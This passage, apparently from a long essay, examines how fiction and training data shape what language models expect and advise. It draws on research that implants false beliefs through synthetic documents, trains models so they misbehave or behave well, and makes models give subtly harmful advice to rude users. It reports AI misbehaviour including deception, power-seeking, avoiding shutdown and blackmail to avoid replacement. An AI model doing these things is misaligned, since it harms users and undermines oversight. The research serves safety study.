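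Her ninety-day deadline fits the idea of a single decisive moment, which campaigns use as much as thrillers do. That idea reduces her problem to one choice, to sign or refuse, with the province's future depending on it. She could instead pass a one-year budget, let the firm run a single district office for six months, keep enough staff to take the work back, and decide again with better information. A story about one great choice makes it harder to notice the steps that are difficult to undo, such as dismissing the last people who understand the old system or handing over the only usable copy of the records. She should spend most of her ninety days on those steps.

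### People have read the same stories

Human advisers grew up with the same films. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that when he brought up advanced AI, the first response was about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He argues that people treat the plot as if it had happened somewhere, in the way they might cite the fall of an Italian city-state. They do this even though they don't believe the films, since nobody who had seen *Terminator* hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the day of its nuclear war. Yudkowsky caught himself doing it too. When someone used a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants don't make people much cleverer, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware.

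He argues that fiction makes the future seem more certain than anyone has grounds to believe. An analyst can give three outcomes and a probability for each, but a novelist has to choose what happens next and add details to make it convincing, so readers come away with a single future.

He also argues that a story distorts the search for possibilities. A bit of evidence, in the mathematical sense, halves the number of equally likely options. Picking one option from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, and after the first 98 only four options remain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few possibilities that deserve attention. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped this step, even if they answer "no". Similarly, an adviser could spend an hour proving to the governor that the firm isn't planning a coup and never ask who will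 pay for the benefits office.

Yudkowsky relies on anecdotes and doesn't measure how far a film shifts anyone's judgment. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) gives better evidence on part of his claim. It reports interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. The students were 19 to 23, and none studied science or engineering. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely these were. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

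The students easily imagined bad futures with plots, such as a war against robots or a dictatorship of machines. Some just named a film, as in the answer "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly short and vague, or were improved versions of present-day conveniences, such as robots that cook and wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted. Eight said that it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted.

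Most of the students did not expect the films to come true. Only two called science fiction highly realistic and six called it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that it exaggerates a real problem. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a story can supply an example without convincing people it will happen, and it counts against any simple theory that people who watch a film come to expect its plot.

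The sample was small and unrepresentative, and interviews like these can't establish that films caused the gap, since bad futures might be easier to describe for other reasons. The distinction between imagining and expecting is still useful for studying models. A model asked for a probability might rate a robot uprising as very unlikely, but still give it half the space in its advice because it has so much material on the subject. The students' good futures also resemble the ordinary-times default, since most kept society as it is and added appliances.

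Human advisers, however, can also draw on experience and direct inquiry. A retired treasury official may have seen *The Terminator*, but she has also sat through two hundred meetings at which nothing notable happened. She remembers contracts that ran eight months late and a computer system that half worked for a decade. Hardly anyone wrote these things down, so her memory partly corrects for reporting bias. She can call another of the firm's customers, visit the benefits office and ask the clerks which cases go wrong. If her advice is bad, she may find out the following year.

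Her advantage is limited because she hasn't lived through an AI-transformed situation either. A model may have learned from far more audit reports than she has read, and with the right tools it can look things up. But direct experience seems to matter. Vicsek and Pinter found that the students in the later group, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some of them, though, thought such fast progress made the films look more realistic.

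### When stories and scenarios earn their place

An adviser who rejected all fiction and futurism would make a different mistake. Considering only recorded outcomes would leave out everything new about the governor's problem, and an event with no recorded cases may still happen.

Some people who work on policy therefore use stories on purpose. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) argues that a well-made story combines anticipation with empathy, because it shows readers what living in a changed world might feel like. He founded a centre at Arizona State University that has commissioned stories about possible near futures since 2016. His best argument, made in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is that good science fiction imagines side effects, the traffic jam as well as the car. A writer who has to describe a character's ordinary day will run into consequences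 that a list of forecasts can leave out.

These supporters know about the recycling that Stross describes. Arizona State University's *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch 'AI Policy Futures'* (2018) announced a project on AI policy and complained that people keep reusing the hopes and fears of *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. Yadav (2024), in *Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, goes further and proposes science fiction as a tool for governments, partly because it has inspired real products. That is weaker support than it looks, because a novel that inspired a device may still have been wrong about the device's effect on wages.

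Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works out, backwards, the steps that would lead there. The governor's staff could start from a province where everyone receives the right benefits on time and clerical work has gone for good. They would soon have to name a tax that doesn't depend on clerks' wages, and then the year in which the legislature would have to pass it. They couldn't learn from the exercise whether the legislature will agree.

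A scenario whose writers state their assumptions has an advantage over a novel or a film like *The Terminator*, because readers can change the assumptions and see what follows. *AI 2027* is a story too, but its writers also published their estimates of computing power, timing and security. A reader who thinks progress will be half as fast can work out which later events no longer follow.

A scenario is a poor guide to how likely its ending is. If a story has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole chain is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Adding detail makes the scenario more vivid but lowers that probability further. A model trained on retellings of a scenario may also have learned the plot without the estimates behind it, since a summary of *AI 2027* is more likely to mention its ending than its assumptions about chips.

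So the defence holds when people use a story to find a possibility and then judge its likelihood by other means. For example, a story might have the firm run the governor's benefits office well for three years and then go bankrupt, by which time nobody in the province remembers how to assess a claim. The governor doesn't need to know how probable this is to see that her contract should require the firm to keep the rules in a readable form and train a few public officials every year. Both measures are cheap and would help in many other futures too. But to refuse the contract altogether, she would need evidence that the firm was likely to fail, and should check its accounts.

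## How training on stories changes what a model expects

The governor's staff can take a possibility from a story and rely on the accountants to estimate how likely it is, because they know which of their papers is the story. A language model may not separate possibility from likelihood as well. In pretraining, it learns to predict novels, audit reports and advertisements in the same way, without labels showing which are true.

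### How a document can change the answer to a different question

A model can learn a statement from its training documents and later apply it in a quite different setting, without seeing the documents again. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it deliberately to give models false beliefs, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They generated 40,000 synthetic documents, which are texts that one model writes and researchers add to another model's training to change what it expects. The documents included textbooks and news articles from a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, an assistant from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to predict all of this text.

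The change probably happens in steps. When the model reaches "preheat the oven to", training adjusts its numbers so that "450" becomes a little more likely. One adjustment might affect only that sentence, but the same claim also appears in textbooks and news articles that share hardly any wording with the recipe. The adjustments that help with all of these texts probably change how the model represents baking in general. The model uses the same numbers to answer a later question about bakeries, even if no document contained that question.

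Two of the findings fit this account. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description, and the model's answers shifted as much in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, though every document was in English.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far 24 false claims on different subjects had spread by asking the model for things each claim would affect only indirectly. For a claim about baking, these included software for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance. The answers mostly fitted the false claims, but the effect was weaker for claims that contradict basic science, such as a different law of gravity.

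Training on fiction can also have uneven effects. The BERT model that Roland and So trained partly on novels improved on particular words, but it was worse on Wikipedia articles overall than the version trained on Wikipedia alone.

A user can also tell a model something in the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim there, the model used it about as readily as one that had learned it from documents. But it often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the model trained on the documents usually defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by training a model on many documents that each begin with a fact inside a special tag. Facts placed in the tag then affected the model nearly as strongly as learned ones on some tests, and less strongly on others. This matters for the governor because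 the model gets the facts of her case only from her message, while its expectations about AI come from training.

### What a fictional label does

A model can learn what happens in a story without treating it as true, just as a reader can know that HAL 9000 runs a spaceship without believing the ship exists. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests only whether models learn what happens. Models trained on documents about invented events became better at predicting the answers to questions about those events, while models trained on ordinary web text did not. Larger models could answer some of the questions before this training, so parts of the invented material were guessable.

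Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to belief by putting a notice at the top of every synthetic document. The notice stated that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A second version also listed which parts were false, and a third labelled the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened the model's belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. The model understood the notices, and when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it recognised them as false.

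A likely reason is that the notice takes up a few sentences, while the rest of the document assumes the claim is true. A model can predict the rest more easily if it represents the claim as true despite the notice.

One kind of label that did work was an instruction to pretend that a list of false facts was true. The researchers trained the model on conversations that opened with this instruction. When they removed it and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer held the false beliefs. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it answers when it is being truthful. The same instruction at the top of a document weakened the beliefs but didn't fully prevent them.

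It is unclear which of these results applies to novels. A novel carries no notice, but it reads as fiction throughout, so a model might keep the story separate from what it believes, as it did when told to pretend. But a story about an automated province contradicts nothing the model knows, and the notices were least effective for plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues also used 40,000 documents for each claim and found that belief weakened when they used 8,000, whereas few claims about a future economy appear that often in a consistent form. A fictional label therefore gives less protection than one might expect, but this experiment doesn't show that models read novels as fact.

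### Four versions of one model

The most thorough test of how text about AI affects a model starts from the beginning of training. Tice and colleagues took four versions of their small research model through pretraining and midtraining. Only the text about AI differed:

- The unfiltered version learned from the collection as it was.
- The filtered version learned from the collection without the documents that matched the word list, with other documents repeated to fill the space.
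- The negative version learned from the unfiltered collection plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
- The positive version had the same addition, but its documents described AI systems that behave well under pressure.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. One action in each scenario was misaligned, meaning that developers would not want it, such as deceiving them, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. One set of 2,671 scenarios came from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and another of 1,503 came from a textbook. Each figure is an average across eight ways of presenting the question, including both orders of the answers.

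For each article-based question, the researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose one of the two actions, and about 2,800 in which it chose the other. They generated none for the textbook questions, so the results on those questions show whether what the model learned extended beyond the situations in the documents.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two rows are for extra versions that received synthetic documents only in a short final stage of a billion tokens. For the results after post-training, the models had the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

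| Version | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Negative documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Negative documents at the end only | 74 | 68 | 48 | 43 |
| Positive documents at the end only | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |

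A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered version's 45% is poor evidence that it expected AI systems to behave badly. The comparison with the filtered version is more informative. That version had seen very little about AI and chose the good action more often, so something in the removed text had made misaligned choices more likely. But because the word list also caught a lot of writing on software, science and military matters, the difference can't be attributed to stories alone.

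Adding positive documents had a much larger effect than removing text, and it also affected scores on the textbook questions. Adding negative documents throughout training raised the article score by six points but did not change the textbook score. When the researchers added them only at the end of training, the effect was large on both sets of questions.

The textbook questions are a limited test of how well a lesson generalizes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format and on similar subjects, so a model could do well by learning what kind of answer such questions call for. Because of the cost, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. That variation could explain part of the difference between 45% and 51%.

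These results are also weaker evidence about fiction than they seem, because the synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science-fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, in versions of the model with filtered data. In one test they added 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. In another they added 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets did far worse than the matched documents, and the rewritten stories had little effect. The researchers suggest that much of a story's text is scenery and plot, and that a small model may not generalize from a character's kindness to a decision about deceiving its developers. Other kinds of story may work better, and Anthropic has trained Claude on stories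 about AI that lives up to its principles.

### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every version the same post-training. The positive version still scored much better than the others, though slightly worse than before. With a stronger instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered version. The differences remained after the researchers trained the finished models on another 700 million tokens of ordinary coding and multiple-choice exercises.

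The negative version had the worst article score of the four main versions before post-training, but unexpectedly did better than both the unfiltered and filtered versions afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour early on may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress.

This explanation is incomplete. The versions that had the negative documents only late in training remained worse than the unfiltered version after the same post-training, so timing must matter too. It is also unclear why the negative version's misaligned choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, though the share of negative documents had not changed. The researchers looked for a mistake in their set-up and found no obvious one. Until someone can explain these results, nobody can predict from the training text alone whether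 a finished assistant will tend towards aligned or misaligned choices.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One copy learned from 230,000 of the positive documents, another from 230,000 of the negative ones, and a third from neither. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it could hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

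On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than in the original study. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions and mostly disappeared in ordinary chat. The chat tests included deception, compliance with OpenAI's written rules, and a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The copy trained on good examples did better on the blackmail scenario, while the copy trained on bad examples did better on difficult trade-offs in fields such as health, economics and law. On longer tasks where the model acts on its own, including coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies had about the same average score.

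Training on either set of documents gave chat results at least as good as training on neither. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets made AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject for the model, however the documents ended. If so, the subject of the documents affected the model much more than their moral did.

OpenAI notes that the documents, which came to about 340 million tokens, may have been too few, or that documents might work better earlier in training. The negative result still counts against a simple reading of the 9% that Tice and colleagues obtained. The effect was strongest where the test most resembled the training documents, and the governor's question is nothing like them.

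### Stories about people

Stories can influence an assistant even if they contain no machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments on the assistants GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, using short stories whose characters are all human. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for help. In some of them, the person asking becomes abusive, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

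Each training example was a request for a story followed by the story, so the format marked the text as fiction. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine, mortgages and faulty circuit breakers. When only 100 of the 6,000 training stories were harmful, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with rude users.

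Some of that 16% may come from a model giving in to an angry user, so the researchers ran a stricter test with fixed messages in which the insult was unrelated to the advice. For example, a user who had once reacted badly to naproxen asked whether to take ibuprofen, a related drug, or acetaminophen. In this test, the model trained on 100 harmful stories almost never chose the dangerous option. The model trained on 2,000 chose it in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario. The evidence is therefore strong when harmful stories make up a third of the stories and weaker when they make up a fiftieth.

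Other experiments, most of them with 8,000 stories, tested which characters an assistant imitates. In half of the stories, a helpful character starts talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character starts talking about crows in the same situation. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 brought up the helpful character's animal in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals to make sure that bees weren't just easier to learn. When they instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. So the model had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one it showed.

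In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters influenced the assistant no more than stories about people did. If this holds up, researchers looking for the source of a model's habits should consider thrillers about bad advisers as well as novels about robots. But the stories were artificial, and the model saw them in high concentration. When the researchers mixed similar stories into text more like a base model's pretraining data, the effect was much weaker.

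Earlier work had hinted at the same thing. As *Story Imprinting* recounts, Grosse and colleagues (2023) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output. In simplified form, the influence of a document *z* on an answer *a* to a question *q* is

$$I(z) = \left.\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\log p_{\epsilon}(a \mid q)\right|_{\epsilon = 0}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer after training in which document *z* had a small extra weight *ε*. A positive value means that more of this document would have made the answer more likely. Retraining a large model for every document would cost far too much, so researchers approximate the result from the finished model.

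One answer they examined was an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. The two texts have little in common beyond the situation. This is a single striking case from an early model, and a document's high rank doesn't show how much of the answer came from it. But the case fits the later experiments, in which a model took on habits from human characters.

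### Do good and bad machines cancel out?

Fiction contains R2-D2 as well as HAL 9000, so the many stories about AI may teach no single lesson. AI Futures Project makes this argument in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* to defend its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It says there are already thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones, along with millions about good and bad people, so one more would make little difference. The group accepts that documents can change a model's behaviour, citing an Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a cheat made Claude cheat more. But it thinks this happens only when the documents are very prominent and later training doesn't correct them.

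In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. Removal should have changed little if good and bad examples cancelled out, so the original mixture seems to have pushed the model toward misaligned choices overall. The test is imperfect because the word list targeted words for harm and risk, and so probably removed more bad examples than good ones.

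About 5.5 billion tokens of positive documents lowered the article score by 36 points, while the same amount of negative documents raised it by only six. Perhaps the collection already held so much about dangerous AI that adding more taught the model little. Timing mattered at least as much as quantity. Adding 500 million tokens of positive documents at the end of training had a larger immediate effect than spreading eleven times as many throughout.

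The bees and crows point to a deeper problem with the objection. Helpful and dismissive characters appeared in equal numbers and had conflicting habits, but the habits did not cancel out. The model learned both and used whichever suited the character it was playing. A model trained equally on stories about friendly and hostile machines might likewise give the governor a warning or a sales pitch, depending on which kind of text her message resembles.

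None of this refutes the narrower claim that one more scenario hardly matters. OpenAI's results also give the objection some support, since models trained on opposite sets of documents often behaved the same way in chat.

### From conduct to advice

Nearly all of these experiments measured conduct, meaning whether a model deceives, cheats, seeks power or sabotages the person it is helping. Even the ibuprofen question tested conduct, because the model trained without the harmful stories answered it safely. The results would apply to advice like the governor's only if several other things were also true.

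Training would have to change what the model expects of the world, not only how it plays its own part. Slocum and colleagues show that this is possible. They trained a model on the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, a number pattern that also appears in shells and flowers. When a user then asked, without mentioning Fibonacci, whether a master's degree in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience, the model recommended the courses and cited invented researchers in support. But the training documents all told one detailed, consistent story, whereas writers on AI-transformed economies disagree about wages, ownership, speed and nearly everything else the governor needs to know.

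*Story Imprinting* comes closest to testing a change in priorities, and it found that stories can evidently change what a model recommends, though not always as their designers planned. In one set of stories, characters with links to elite universities argued for protecting future generations, and characters from less prestigious ones argued for helping people alive now. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 55% of open questions, compared with 28% when the researchers had assigned the universities at random. The result was less clear when the model had to choose between charities. The original model chose the future-focused charity 16% of the time, and the model trained on stories with randomly assigned universities chose it 69% of the time. Most of that shift came from the stories as a whole, regardless of which characters held which view.

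The governor's question would also have to prompt the model to draw on what it had learned. She writes about receipts, a contract and a budget deadline, which the model may associate more with public finance than with rebellious machines. The effects faded in OpenAI's chat tests, which is a reason to doubt that her question would be enough. Any expectation would also have to survive post-training, which can reverse it, as the results for the negative version show.

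Finally, the expectation would have to outweigh whatever else the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model has learned a great deal about how tenders work and how to add up a budget, so stories should have little effect on those parts of the advice. Stories could have more effect where the model has no firm knowledge to contradict them, such as on how fast the firm's systems will improve or what those systems will do once they run the office.

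A direct experiment would leave the assistant's own role out of the training documents. Researchers would train one copy of a model on accounts of provinces where AI-run offices worked well and another on accounts of provinces where they failed, keeping the budgets and laws the same. They would then ask each copy the governor's question and compare the recommendations. None of the studies described here did this.

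## What post-training adds and removes

If the governor's AI assistant tells her to sign with the firm, the advice could come from marketing text in pretraining, or from post-training in which people or other models rated enthusiastic answers above hesitant ones. Anyone who wants to correct the advice needs to know which, because changing the pretraining text may do little about a bias learned from those ratings.

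### How examples and judgments change a model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of an assistant's replies. The training method is the same as in pretraining.

Preference optimisation comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labelled. In one version, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods normally keep the assistant close to a reference model, usually the version produced by SFT.

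Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the relation on which DPO rests. Rearranged, it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is that answer's probability under the reference model, and *r* is its reward. A larger *β* keeps the assistant closer to the reference model. The formula has the same form as the Bayesian formula for the man's lifespan, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in place of the likelihood.

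Suppose the reference model is four times as likely to tell the governor to draw on reserves as to sign. If the judges' reward for signing is higher by *β*, the odds shift towards signing by a factor of 2.7, but drawing on reserves remains more likely. If it is higher by 2*β*, the factor is 7.4 and signing becomes almost twice as likely as drawing on reserves. If the judges like both answers equally, the odds stay at four to one. Real training only approximates this, but the example suggests that preference optimisation overrides an earlier leaning only where the judges consistently favour something else.

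### Where a recommendation forms

The most direct evidence on where models' recommendations come from is about shopping. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud computing. In separate questions, each model had to name a brand, choose one and recommend one. In a fourth, it had to recommend a brand and then say which one it would pick.

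| What the models had to do | Answers that match the brand the model itself usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the models' most common brand differs from the one they name |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then say which they would pick | 31% | 26 |

The models mostly named market leaders but picked smaller or more specialised brands. They picked Brooks instead of Nike, Firefox instead of Chrome and Signal instead of WhatsApp. They also tended to agree on the replacement, and the most common brand still made up 60% to 69% of the answers when they had to choose, recommend or pick. But the market leader also appeared in 83% of their recommendation lists. Web search may not change this, because in a spot check Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web in all 42 categories and never did.

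To find where the change happens, Parikh used Tulu 3 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Olmo 3 7B, three open models whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. Base models can't reliably answer questions, but they can finish sentences. After "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", Tulu's base model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10 of 20. So after pretraining alone, the model already tended to recommend a different browser from the one it named as well known. Phrasing the sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in seven to ten of 16 categories, depending on the model.

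The next test gave the models at every training stage the same list of three brands, in both orders, and started the reply with "I'd pick". In the 26 categories where the models had picked a different brand from the one they named, Parikh compared the probabilities of those two brands. The picked brand's share was 54% to 63% in the base models and 52% to 58% after SFT. DPO then raised it by 24 points in Olmo 3 7B, 11 in Tulu and 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B, and it stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

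The preference data contained almost no brands from which a model could have learned this. In 260,000 pairs used for Olmo 3, a search for brand recommendations in these categories found the picked brand in three preferred answers and one rejected answer. The shift also appeared in choices that didn't involve brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO.

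Parikh suspects that the brand preference comes from the models that rate the answers. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model recommended different brands, DPO moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice (90% interval 2 to 14), though this test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the rating did. A similar test on the Olmo models, which had no single judge, found no clear movement. The search for brand names could also have missed indirect associations in the data.

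The three open models come from one laboratory and have similar training recipes, so other developers' models may acquire their taste differently. The largest figure, 24 points, measures a change in probabilities on a fixed list, and a user might have noticed a much smaller change. When Olmo 3 7B picked from lists it had written itself, its choices hardly changed at DPO, going from 34% to 36%, and reached 42% only after reinforcement learning.

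### The same method for advice about AI

Trabelsi and colleagues found that models tend to recommend AI when giving everyday advice. The method could show at which stage of training they acquire this tendency. Researchers would first have base models finish two sentences, "A common response to falling tax receipts is" and "If your province has lost a fifth of its income tax, I recommend". They would then give the model from each stage the governor's facts and the same three options for the benefits office: hire the AI firm, hire a conventional contractor, or keep the work in public hands.

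A strong preference for the AI firm in the base model would point to pretraining as the source. A jump after SFT would point to the example answers, and a jump after preference optimisation would point to the judges. In that last case, researchers could search the preference data for advice on public contracts to see whether the judges had favoured AI directly or the preference had come from unrelated comparisons.

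Policies are harder to score than brands because people can word the same policy in many ways, and a long phrase is less probable than a short one. Short labels for the options would help, as long as researchers also varied the order of the options. They would also need to collect full replies, since probabilities and written answers can diverge, as they did for Olmo 3 7B. Even a clear result for the base model would only point to pretraining text in general. Researchers would have to compare models trained on different text to separate the effect of novels from that of marketing.

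### When the example answers set the view

In the brand study, SFT mostly didn't change which brand a model picked. Bhatia and colleagues found nearly the opposite for opinions. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

One set of example answers, WildChat, contains real conversations with an older OpenAI model and is mostly neutral. Another, Alpaca, contains machine-written tasks and answers that tend to be supportive. Training on WildChat made the smallest Llama model 38 points more neutral on immigration, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca made it 15 points more supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and any opinions they taught were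 accidental.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation on two popular datasets then had a minimal effect. "Minimal" seems too strong, since one method moved support on climate change by 27 points, but most of the shifts were smaller. They attribute the limited effect to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. They therefore made 9,453 pairs with opposing stances. DPO on these pairs greatly strengthened a view that the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards a view it had rarely expressed. The formula above would suggest this result, because overcoming a small starting probability takes a large reward.

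The two studies examined different models and different kinds of answer, so they don't necessarily conflict. One possible link is that judges who reward a knowledgeable tone also make a model more likely to give the answers that usually come with that tone. For example, a running enthusiast's review is more likely to recommend Brooks than Nike. This is a guess, but it would explain how pairs that don't mention shoes could change a model's shoe recommendations.

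In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three base models on these mixtures, either with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, by another form of reinforcement learning, or by both.

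All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance on questions covered in training. For example, if 70% of the training answers took one group's side, the model would typically side with that group on more than 70% of the questions. The effect was weaker on questions that training hadn't covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed closer to the proportions in the data.

When models already had a preference, more SFT on balanced answers brought them back to roughly equal agreement with both groups. DPO on balanced pairs left them close to where they had started, as expected from the formula when the judgments favour neither side. If the governor's assistant already had a strong preference for AI firms, DPO with even-handed judgments might not remove it.

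Liu and colleagues also had models with known political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including school mathematics problems. Smaller models trained on those answers took on the leanings in every combination tested. So developers who train one model on another's answers can pass on a preference without including any example of it. This makes it more plausible that a judge's or teacher's taste could reach an assistant through seemingly unrelated data, though the experiment trained models on answers rather than preference judgments.

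### What pretraining leaves behind

A leaning that first appears after fine-tuning may not come from the example answers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reported that pretrained models showed little or no bias on tests of human-like errors in judgment, while fine-tuned ones showed a lot. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether such biases come from the fine-tuning data. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own example answers and on each other's, three times for each combination. They measured 32 biases, including the tendency to prefer a treatment when it is described by its survival rate rather than its death rate.

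The models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same example answers. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by example answers scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so much of the variation had other causes. The two models also differ in architecture, so the pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned, but they didn't study preference optimisation separately.

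Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a tendency that pretraining left hidden. If the preference for AI jumped after SFT in the proposed test of advice about AI, the jump could have come from the example answers or from the base model. Researchers could tell which by swapping the example answers between two base models and checking whether the preference changed with the answers or with the base model.

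Post-training also removes some of a model's ability to predict human behavior. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but the gap for instruction-following Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

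This could matter to the governor, whose plans depend on whether dismissed clerks will retrain, move away or claim benefits. A post-trained assistant may calculate her deficit more reliably than a base model but predict the clerks' choices slightly less accurately. Many of the experiments differ greatly from such decisions, though, including one in which participants judge whether "bunkpunk" is a word. The loss isn't inevitable. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of this kind, predicted people's responses in new tasks better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

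### Do models spring back?

If post-training only covers up earlier tendencies, more training might uncover them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this happens, and they call it elasticity. In their account, a small amount of further fine-tuning moves a post-trained model back towards its pretraining behaviour.

They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring more, and the dataset with less text is the weaker spring:

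$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset and *Δ* is how much worse the model fits it after the disturbance. Tice and colleagues trained their small research model on almost 140 times as much text before post-training as its example conversations contained. On this account, a disturbance would worsen the model's fit to the conversations almost 140 times as much as its fit to the earlier text.

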